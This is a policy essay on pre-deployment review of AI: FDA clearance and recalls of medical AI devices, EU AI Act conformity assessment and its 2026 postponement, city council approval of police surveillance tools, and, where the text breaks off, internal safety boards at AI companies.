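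Generative AI is hard to review because it can answer almost any question. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests assessing generative AI devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmark tests and then with confirmation in clinical use. But the FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, so it usually will not review a general chatbot whose maker does not offer it for diagnosis, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to the chatbot.

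### Recalls and missing trials

Recalls are the easiest evidence to find on whether the FDA clears faulty AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

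Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came in 2020 or later. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest, as a question for further research, that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Public companies may also have more customers who report faults.

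About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which inflates the share of early ones. The study's survival estimates, which account for this, still show that the risk is highest in the first year: 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that.

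A recall doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, and companies can fix some faults with updates that don't count as recalls. Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries, so a device listed as untested may have had tests that its maker did not report. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The study's biggest limitation for judging the FDA is that it has no comparison group of similar software sold without review. It therefore shows that faulty devices get through review, but not how many the FDA kept off the market.

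Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and likewise found more recalls among those missing information on clinical studies. The two samples probably overlap heavily, so their findings are only partly independent.

Estimates of how many devices had prospective tests vary with what researchers count:

- Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, found that 126 of 130 devices had only retrospective tests, which use data collected earlier.
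- Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published validation of 521 devices. They found prospective studies for 148 and no clinical validation data for 226.
- Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices, and nearly half did not state a study design at all.

A retrospective test may be enough for software that measures the size of an organ, because the organ can be measured on old scans. It reveals much less about whether doctors will ignore the software's warnings or trust it too much. The recall studies suggest that the FDA should ask for prospective evidence more often, but they can't establish how many recalls this would prevent, because companies that run good trials may also be better at building software.

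### The cost of going first

The first company to sell a new kind of device usually spends longer in FDA review than its followers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the difference was 34%, or 7.2 months, for high-risk devices that needed premarket approval. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

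Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to technological novelty but fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it expected. This suggests that much of the delay comes from companies and reviewers working out the requirements as they go, and that a regulator can reduce it without lowering its standards.

The devices Stern studied mostly predate modern medical AI and belong to a higher risk class than most of it. The nearest comparison in current data is the 109-day difference between the average De Novo request and the average 510(k). Some requests take much longer. According to Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026), the FDA granted a De Novo in April 2026 for neuropacs, software that helps distinguish Parkinson's disease from similar conditions. The request has a 2024 reference number, so it took at least 15 months. IDx-DR took only 89 days, but it was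 in a programme that gives promising devices extra attention.

The delay probably matters more to a small company than the fee. For a start-up that spends $500,000 a month and has nothing else to sell, an extra 109 days would cost about $1.8 million, more than forty times the difference between the two small-business fees. BTIG's analyst similarly says that the timing of approval affects how long a company's money lasts, particularly for smaller companies.

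A company might sensibly let a competitor go first, then use the competitor's device as the comparison in a cheaper and faster 510(k). Stern found that small firms were less likely to go first. If every company waits, patients go without a useful product. The FDA could encourage companies to go first by charging them less or publishing its requirements earlier. From October 2027 it plans to widen fee reductions and waivers for small US businesses, but this will not shorten their wait for authorization.

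FDA review has not restricted medical AI to a few large companies. Public companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied, and privately held companies, some of them large, made the rest.

### Whether an FDA for AI could work

Critics of the White House's review of frontier models compared it to an FDA for AI, and some researchers have seriously proposed creating one. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell conclude that approval regulation would suit frontier models poorly if governments simply copied the FDA's approach.

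The FDA's review of most medical AI would not clearly meet a definition of approval regulation that includes compulsory testing, since the agency can clear a device through the 510(k) process without any prospective trial. The FDA's record with medical AI is therefore better evidence about a lighter form of review than about the system it uses for new drugs.

Change control plans partly address the objection that regulators would struggle to define a product that can change after approval, but they work because a medical device has a stated purpose. The maker of nodule-detection software can list its likely updates and test each one against the same measure. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a useful list would be much harder to write.

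They also point to deep uncertainty, in which nobody can say how likely a harm is or perhaps even what form it would take. A study of 819 patients can estimate how often IDx-DR misses eye disease to within a few percentage points, but no comparable trial can estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a pandemic. Evaluators can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, but the outcome also depends on who uses the model and what defences exist.

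Another difficulty is that harms may spread beyond a system's users. A faulty retinal scanner mainly harms the patients it examines, and hospitals can stop using it. A model that writes a self-spreading computer virus could harm people who have never used it, and withdrawing the model would not remove the virus. This is a reason to check models before release, but it also means that a small trial among volunteers would be a poor way to estimate the total damage.

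Responsibility for AI is also split among many parties. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it, and a third may sell it to the people who misuse it. The FDA, by contrast, can usually hold a single applicant to its promises.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods, which could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval and proposes a scheme for frontier models, but it too lists groundwork that governments should do first. The papers differ more on how likely the obstacles are to go away than on whether approval was ready in 2024.

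Supporters of approval requirements for AI can reasonably point to the FDA's history when critics object that tests are not good enough yet. In 1962, Congress required proof that drugs work, and the agency then did much to shape the modern system of phased clinical trials, as Carpenter describes in *Reputation and Power* (2010). An AI regulator with a veto might likewise push companies to develop better tests. Until those tests existed, the regulator would make more mistakes, and a wrongly approved frontier model could do far more damage than most bad drugs.

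The 510(k) pathway would be the worst part of the FDA's system to copy for other high-risk AI. A developer could get each new model cleared by showing that it was similar to the previous one, until the newest was far more capable than any that had been fully reviewed. Medical software can drift in the same way, but each device still has a narrow use, and a doctor or patient may notice when it fails.

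## Third-party certification under European Union law

The European Union (EU) leaves the review of medical AI, which the FDA handles in the United States, to about fifty notified bodies. These are organisations, many of them private companies, that a member state has authorised to certify products. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses notified bodies for some other kinds of AI, but it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules before they began to apply, so the best evidence on how certification might work comes from medical devices.

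### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act requires only high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

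A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgement and register the system in an EU database. Draft guidelines from the European Commission limit the exemption. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under these guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot overturn its output.

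The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who carries out each assessment:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies official standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| The seven other Annex III areas | The provider |
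| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

The biometric entry covers identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use such a system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

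### A hiring tool and a medical device

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe how such a tool works. It extracts details from CVs, turns them into numbers that it can compare with a job description, scores each applicant and gives the recruiter a shortlist. Annex III names the filtering of applications, so the tool is high-risk and the company assesses it in these steps:

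1. It sets up a process for managing risks and checks the quality of its data.
2. It writes technical documentation, makes the software keep logs and prepares instructions for employers.
3. It gives recruiters a way to override the ranking, and tests the tool's accuracy and security.
4. Its own staff check this work, and the company's quality management system, against the Act.
5. It registers the tool in the EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling.

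Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before launch, so later enforcement is very important. Authorities can examine the tool after launch, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governments struggle to pay for the expertise that enforcement needs.

Even an honest company may struggle to assess its own tool if the tool uses another firm's general-purpose model. The company is legally responsible for the result but may not know enough about the model to show that the tool complies. Punzi and colleagues warn that these gaps in knowledge could prevent companies from collecting the necessary evidence. A notified body would face the same gaps but could refuse a certificate, whereas a company close to its launch date has a reason to accept weak evidence.

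Now suppose another company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, puts most diagnostic software in a class that needs a notified body. The company's route is longer:

1. It chooses a notified body authorised to assess that type of device, applies and signs a contract.
2. The notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the device's technical documentation, including the clinical evidence.
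3. The company answers questions and corrects problems until the body issues a certificate or refuses one.
4. The company puts the CE mark on its product, which allows sale throughout the EU, and the notified body returns for regular audits.

From August 2028, this assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The notified body will be able to ask for the training data and, if it finds the company's tests inadequate, run its own. As with the FDA's change control plans, the company can make changes it specified in the original assessment without a new assessment.

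Third-party certification has weaknesses. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private firms under contract to the companies they assess. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires third-party assessment, even though adding AI may make a previously harmless product dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices therefore fall outside the high-risk class, including some whose failure could kill a patient.

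The July 2026 amendments now require notified bodies to audit the maker's quality management system for high-risk AI in most regulated products. This may resolve another criticism, that some product laws let a notified body examine a product without that audit, so nobody would check how the company monitors its AI after release.

### What compliance might cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft, and they all depend heavily on how much AI would count as high-risk. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) prepared the figures for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. According to DataGuidance's *EU* notice, their headline estimate was that compliance would add 17% to the cost of investing in AI. They assumed that high-risk systems would account for 10% of that investment. Axel Voss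 (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, noted their caveat that nobody knew the real share.

If the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, a 10% share would mean €17 million in compliance costs for every €1 billion that companies invest in AI. A 30% share would mean €51 million.

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) used the same study to make a much more alarming estimate, that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) accused of speaking for large technology companies. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the original study, published a rebuttal.

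Setting up a quality management system can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller counted this cost, while Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had such systems. That belief is more plausible for a medical device maker than for a start-up selling hiring software, so the Commission's approach probably understates the cost to new firms.

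Mueller's report also said that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was the highest figure one expert gave for a medical device company of 100 people building a quality system from scratch. The figure was misleading as a typical cost for a company of fewer than 50 people.

More recent figures come mainly from people who want changes to the Act. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts compliance at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Over five years that would be €16.5 billion, about half of Mueller's total. *Making digital regulation work*, a 2025 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that costs for smaller firms will start at about €200,000 a year. None of these figures accounts for the value of any harm the Act prevents. No company has yet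 had to comply with the high-risk rules, so nobody can check the estimates against real spending.

### What happens when certifiers are scarce

The MDR shows what can go wrong when a law needs more certification than notified bodies can supply. It replaced older and looser rules, so manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale as well as for new ones. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed every notified body and gives these running totals:

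| Date | Applications filed | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between the columns includes applications that failed or that manufacturers withdrew, as well as those still pending. Another 9,724 applications were only for changes to existing certificates. A gap remains even without those changes and reissued certificates, and about 23,200 applications had led to about 9,700 first-time certificates.

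Among notified bodies that had certified both a quality system and a product, 51% said the process usually took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and another 41% said it took longer. Both waits are more than twice the average for US 510(k) clearance. The percentages are shares of notified bodies, not devices, so the typical device may have waited for less or more time.

The shortage of notified bodies explains only part of the delay. Just 14 of the 52 notified bodies said more than half of the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises a survey released in August 2025, reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the process time and notified bodies for 42%. At those shares, a notified body would account for a little over six months of a 15-month wait.

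Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, or about 3%, most often because the device fell outside the body's authorised scope or the application was incomplete. The refusal count is a poor measure of strictness. Notified bodies rarely cited a lack of resources, probably because an overstretched one can take longer instead of refusing.

Patients can lose access to useful devices when certification becomes too slow or expensive. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission in which more than half of EU medical device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Companies may have dropped some products because they sold badly or lacked good evidence, so the figure does not measure how many useful devices were lost. The reductions also reflect the complexity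 of the rules, not just the shortage of certifiers.

The EU responded by extending the deadlines. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In March 2023, lawmakers let most devices that already had one stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if their makers applied for a new certificate by May 2024. The number of applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024, much faster than in the months before or after. Lawmakers later extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests too.

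The extensions protected patients who relied on older devices, but a company with a new device still had to wait for its certificate. The shortage therefore gave established products an advantage over new ones, even when the new ones were safer.

Certification work is also concentrated. By the end of 2025, only two of the 41 notified bodies in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. If one of the largest closed or lost its authorisation, the others would struggle to take on its clients.

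### The postponement of July 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. A law postponing them came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). It delays the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

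*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late technical standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The European Commission's proposal also cited delays in designating certifiers.

A shortage of notified bodies cannot justify the delay for hiring tools, because their providers assess the tools themselves. It is a much better reason to delay for biometric systems, which a notified body must assess until there are official standards to follow.

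The industry case rests mainly on the standards. *Making digital regulation work* counted about 35 in preparation, most of which would be ready only in late 2025 or early 2026, and estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one. The Act does not require providers to use the standards, so a company could have designed its own way to comply by August 2026, but it might have had to redo expensive work once the standards appeared. Industry groups also complain that the Act repeats or conflicts with other EU rules.

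Consumer groups warned that the pause could weaken safeguards in sensitive areas, according to AI CERTs' *EU Omnibus Delay Reshapes Regulatory Compliance Timeline*. For another 16 months, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants need not meet the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight. Discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software caused the rejection. The delay also rewards companies that did not prepare, and may encourage them to expect another delay.

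The delay could have effects beyond the new dates. A company that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements. This exemption is more limited for systems intended for public authorities, which the Act requires to comply by August 2030.

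The Omnibus is also meant to increase the supply of certifiers. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can temporarily assess the AI in them if their earlier authorisation covered certain requirements, including AI expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the law's introduction, this power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the rules for those products begin. Manufacturers could then have too few certifiers when demand is highest, because some bodies may still be waiting for designation.

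Machinery makers got a larger concession. Lawmakers exempted AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the German chancellor had lobbied for the exemption.

### What can be known before the rules apply

Nobody yet knows whether the high-risk rules prevent harm. Some companies may already have improved or abandoned products in anticipation, but there is no reliable count. Experience with medical devices is a warning that certifiers may lack capacity. That concern applies most directly to biometric systems and AI in regulated products, and much less to hiring or education software, which will not have to wait for a certifier.

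For high-risk systems that companies assess themselves, the main uncertainty is whether the companies will judge their own products honestly and competently. Counting signed declarations would not answer this, because careless companies can sign them too. Authorities could learn more by having outsiders repeat the assessments for a random sample of these systems. The results would also help the Commission decide whether to extend outside assessment to more of Annex III.

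Researchers could also compare hiring tools launched just before and just after December 2027, but this would overstate the rules' effect if companies rushed to release their weakest products before the deadline.

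## City council votes on police surveillance technology

In several US cities, ordinances require the police to get the elected council's permission before they buy or use surveillance technology such as licence-plate readers, drones and face recognition. These ordinances are the clearest ratification requirement on AI now in force, because the police choose a system but cannot lawfully use it until the council approves it. Councillors can refuse a product that works as advertised because they don't want it in their city, whereas the EU's certifiers check whether a product meets a standard.

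In *Privacy Localism*, a legal study of Seattle and New York, Rubinstein attributes the rise of local privacy laws partly to inaction by Congress and the states and partly to demands for police reform.

### San Diego's ordinance

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, mainly to collect data on traffic and parking. The police took well over a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and they began using the footage in 2018. It helped solve a fatal shooting and later convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But residents had never agreed to police cameras, and the city shut the system down in 2020. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that campaigned against the cameras.

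The council responded in August 2022 with the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance. Under the amended text in the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), a new police tool goes through these steps:

1. The police draft a use policy and hold a public meeting in each council district where they would use the tool.
2. They write an impact report on the tool's cost, its likely effects on civil rights and the alternatives they considered.
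3. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, can support the policy, propose changes, object or take no position. If it does nothing for 90 days, the police can go to the council without its advice.
4. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would be cheaper and less intrusive. It can amend the policy first.
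5. The police report on the tool every year, and the council can then change or withdraw its approval.

A proposal can therefore move forward if the board does not act, but the police cannot use a new tool until the council approves it, however long that takes. They must stop using a tool they already had before September 2022 if the council does not approve it within four meetings of first considering it. In an emergency they can use an unapproved tool, but they must report this immediately and stop when the emergency ends.

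### Three hundred technologies

The original definition of surveillance technology covered more than 300 items. KPBS (2024) reported that these included drones and tools for breaking phone encryption, but also internet search engines and software for email newsletters. The ordinance gave the city one year to review everything it already used. In 2023, with no reviews complete, the council extended the deadline to September 2026. StateScoop calculated that the city would have to review seven or eight technologies a month to meet it.

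By January 2024, San Diego had finished one review, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Signs Sweeping Changes to Surveillance Law*. That review covered a network of cameras and licence-plate readers and took eight months. At that rate, 300 reviews done one at a time would take 200 years.

City officials blamed a cumbersome process that made it hard to apply for grants and renew contracts. Privacy advocates replied that the city had failed to take basic steps, such as listing its technologies or filling a vacancy on the board. Both explanations are plausible. Eight months of hearings on a search engine were unnecessary, but the city also neglected the board. The board cancelled its June and July 2024 meetings because it had too few members for a quorum, while a lawyer who had asked twice about joining got no reply (KPBS, 2024).

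The council voted 6–2 in January 2024 to narrow the ordinance. Anyanetu and Parsi (2023) had told the council in *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance* that the board's leaders welcomed the aim of making it clearer. But the amendments went well beyond office software, also exempting regional police databases and the fixed security cameras that guard city property. The digital-rights group EFF called the vote a "stunning reversal". One speaker at the hearing suggested a fast track for grant-dependent technologies, which would have dealt with the grant problem without removing police databases from review.

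The amended text also relaxed the deadline for finishing reviews of older technology. Starting in September 2026, departments must submit at least one older technology a month until they have submitted them all. If 100 remained, this could take more than eight years at the minimum rate.

In December 2025, the San Diego City Council renewed 54 police policies at one meeting after nearly six hours of comment and discussion, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). That is an average of less than seven minutes per policy. The council split only on licence-plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights, so the other 52 policies, which passed unanimously, probably got much less time.

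Delay is the best-documented drawback of these ordinances. None of the four cities examined here appears to have published the staff hours that its reviews take. San Diego's annual reports must give the yearly cost of using each technology, including staff, but this doesn't cover the cost of reviewing it. Some of the paperwork clearly has little value. For example, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's June *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes an annual report on video transmitters that the police had not used all year.

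### Councils that overrule their advisers

Oakland's standing Privacy Advisory Commission reviews each surveillance technology before the city council votes. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police proposal to expand the city's camera network under a contract with Flock Safety, which supplied the city's licence-plate readers. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) describes how a council committee then split 2–2 after more than three hours of mostly hostile comments. Two commissioners resigned and, according to Local News Matters, blamed the city's growing emphasis on mass surveillance. The full council approved the contract anyway in December.

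The review delayed the contract by about two months and seems to have changed it. According to *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, the council voted 7–1 for a two-year deal worth about $2 million. The council banned sharing data with immigration authorities, required quarterly independent audits and two approvals for any new data-sharing arrangement, and ordered a new tender within 18 months.

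Seattle passed its surveillance ordinance in 2017 and spent years reviewing the technologies it already had, in five groups. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists every group as approved. In October 2024 the council approved a pilot of police street cameras and asked for evaluations at the end of 2025 and 2026.

Seattle's city council expanded the pilot in September 2025, before the first evaluation was due. In two 7–2 votes, it added cameras in three areas and gave the police access to 145 traffic cameras, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*. The police chief had argued in a letter to the council that the cameras would protect the public and help victims of crime. The city's civil rights office and its Community Police Commission had raised concerns.

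Seattle's advisory group did not have to assess the expansion. The ordinance treats a change to an approved technology as a "material update", which needs a council vote but no new assessment of its effects on civil liberties. The City of Seattle reported three such updates in 2025 and, up to September, no new technologies that needed a full report. Much of the growth in police surveillance could happen through material updates, because a city that already has cameras can keep adding more.

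| Decision | Advisers' view | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, September 2025: more street cameras | No new assessment required | Approved 7–2 |
| Oakland, December 2025: larger camera network | Opposed 4–2 | Approved 7–1, with conditions |
| San Diego, December 2025: licence-plate readers | Stop until the police make changes | Approved 5–3 |

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had gone further than Oakland's commission, telling the council in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, and the police chief said they had expanded audits and tightened data-sharing rules, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). A majority of the council was satisfied with these steps.

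### San Diego withdraws its approval

Eleven months later, the same council voted to shut the cameras off. A majority had voted to continue the Flock contract as recently as June 2026, but support weakened in the autumn as residents worried that the federal government would use the readers for immigration enforcement. On November 12, news broke that the police had allegedly used them to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report, describes how a councilman who had long supported the readers changed his mind that day.

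San Diego's council president moved the annual review up from December to November 16. Councillors voted 7–0 to end the use of licence-plate readers. According to *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026), they also voted 5–2 to reject the policy for the streetlight cameras, because the nearly $12 million contract did not allow the city to keep either technology without the other. By noon the next day, only two police department administrators still had access.

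San Diego's vote shows that a council can withdraw approval quickly, even after a city has installed about 500 cameras. The annual review gave opponents a fixed date for a decision, and councillors did not have to wait for the contract to end. Political pressure can have a similar effect without a council vote. *After Flock Safety backlash, San Diego could become largest city* (Balc, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles police decided in July 2026 to stop working with Flock, which ran 138 cameras there. San Diego's decision was more complete, because Los Angeles kept its other suppliers of licence-plate readers.

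The ordinance is harder to credit with preventing misuse. The council approved the readers in 2023 and several times afterwards, and it acted only after journalists reported the alleged tracking. If the council had followed the board's advice in November 2025, the readers would have been off for most of the next year, which might have prevented the tracking, depending on when it happened.

San Diego police say the license plate readers had helped with hundreds of investigations since 2024, including murders and attempted kidnappings. It's unclear how many of those cases they would have failed to solve without the readers, so the shutdown's effect on solving crimes is also unknown. Researchers could now estimate it by comparing the city's rate of solved car thefts with the rates in nearby cities that kept their cameras.

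### San Francisco lets the police start first

San Francisco's 2019 surveillance law banned the police from using face recognition. For other new surveillance tools, they had to explain why they needed each one and how they would use it, then get the Board of Supervisors' approval. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E with 54.09% in favour (Ballotpedia, *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*). The police can now use a new technology for at least a year before the board may disapprove it, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Implementation of Proposition E* (2024).

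Supporters argued that oversight delayed useful tools. According to Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*, one of the mayor's staff described the first year as a pilot in which the police could experiment. A board that votes after a year could have local evidence to consider, but someone has to collect it, and Seattle's council expanded its pilot without waiting for any. By the time of the vote, the police will also have spent the money and trained their officers. San Diego could turn off its cameras within a day, but a city cannot recall data it has already shared with other agencies.

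Opponents of the measure disputed the ballot summary, which said that the police could install cameras with face recognition without approval. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that the existing ban on face recognition remained, according to a WIRED article reposted by HITB.

Proposition E also protects police technology by requiring ratification of new restrictions on its use. The Police Commission, a civilian body that sets police policy, can no longer impose these restrictions unless the Board of Supervisors approves them. If the Board doesn't approve a restriction on a camera, San Francisco police can keep using the camera without it, whereas San Diego police need the council's agreement before they can turn on a new camera.

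### Software that the ordinances miss

*Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019), the main academic study of these laws, examined Seattle's ordinance in detail and surveyed five other cities. It found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a surveillance technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. The ordinance covered these technologies, but reviewers who don't know that a system makes predictions won't ask how often it is wrong, or for whom. Young and colleagues recommend that laws distinguish more finely between types of information system, and that cities add risk assessments to their reviews.

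San Diego's 2024 amendments leave a larger gap. The ordinance now exempts software that the police use to analyse data from approved or exempt technology. A department could therefore seemingly add AI to the security cameras on city buildings without a vote on either the cameras or the software. The gap is smaller for approved cameras, because the police still need permission to use them for a purpose that their policy doesn't describe. If the police write that policy broadly, fewer new uses will need permission.

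The ordinance also exempts technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees. The police might cite this exemption to defend using licence-plate readers to track an officer, but it would not obviously cover tracking a civilian.

### Unapproved face recognition in New Orleans

A council can vote only on technology it knows about. New Orleans restricted police face recognition in a 2022 ordinance. But from 2023, officers received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit whose cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The police superintendent concluded that the alerts probably broke the ordinance. She paused them in April 2025, as the *Washington Post* was asking about them, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025).

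She then asked the council to allow them. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she cited an escape from the city's jail in May, when Project NOLA used face recognition to track one of the escaped prisoners. The council considered an ordinance that would have authorised the system, which had already been in use for about two years. The ACLU called the programme a radical escalation of surveillance that flouted local law. The head of Project NOLA told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about the technology from the start. If so, the council's oversight was even weaker, because it failed to stop a system that was not really secret.

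Because the police did not own the cameras, this kind of system is hard to regulate with a rule about what police departments buy. San Diego's ordinance covers use as well as purchases, but it also allows anyone to give the police information from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation. The operator of a private network that sent alerts to San Diego officers could argue that this exception covers the alerts.

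San Diego lets residents enforce its surveillance ordinance in court. Someone the police monitored in material violation of the ordinance can sue for at least $1,000, but the city first gets 30 days to fix the problem, and the court can award no more than $15,000 in legal fees. Few lawyers would sue a police department for that amount, and people who never find out that a camera identified them cannot sue.

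## Safety boards inside AI companies

AI companies usually choose the people who review their models, unlike police departments, which have to persuade an elected council. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have internal bodies that examine a new model before release. Most of these bodies either advise executives or consist of them. An OpenAI board committee has the clearest veto, but outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever used it.

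### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's first reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints its members. Staff report to the group on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the group recommends what to do next. The review is advisory because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, lets leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations.

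The Safety and Security Committee sits above the group and is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI (2025) told the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee does not have to approve each model, so a release goes ahead unless the committee objects.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, forbids deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it would be hard to prove a violation of a rule this flexible.

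Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, a post it committed to keeping in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024 while serving as chief science officer, so he was reviewing models he was helping to build.

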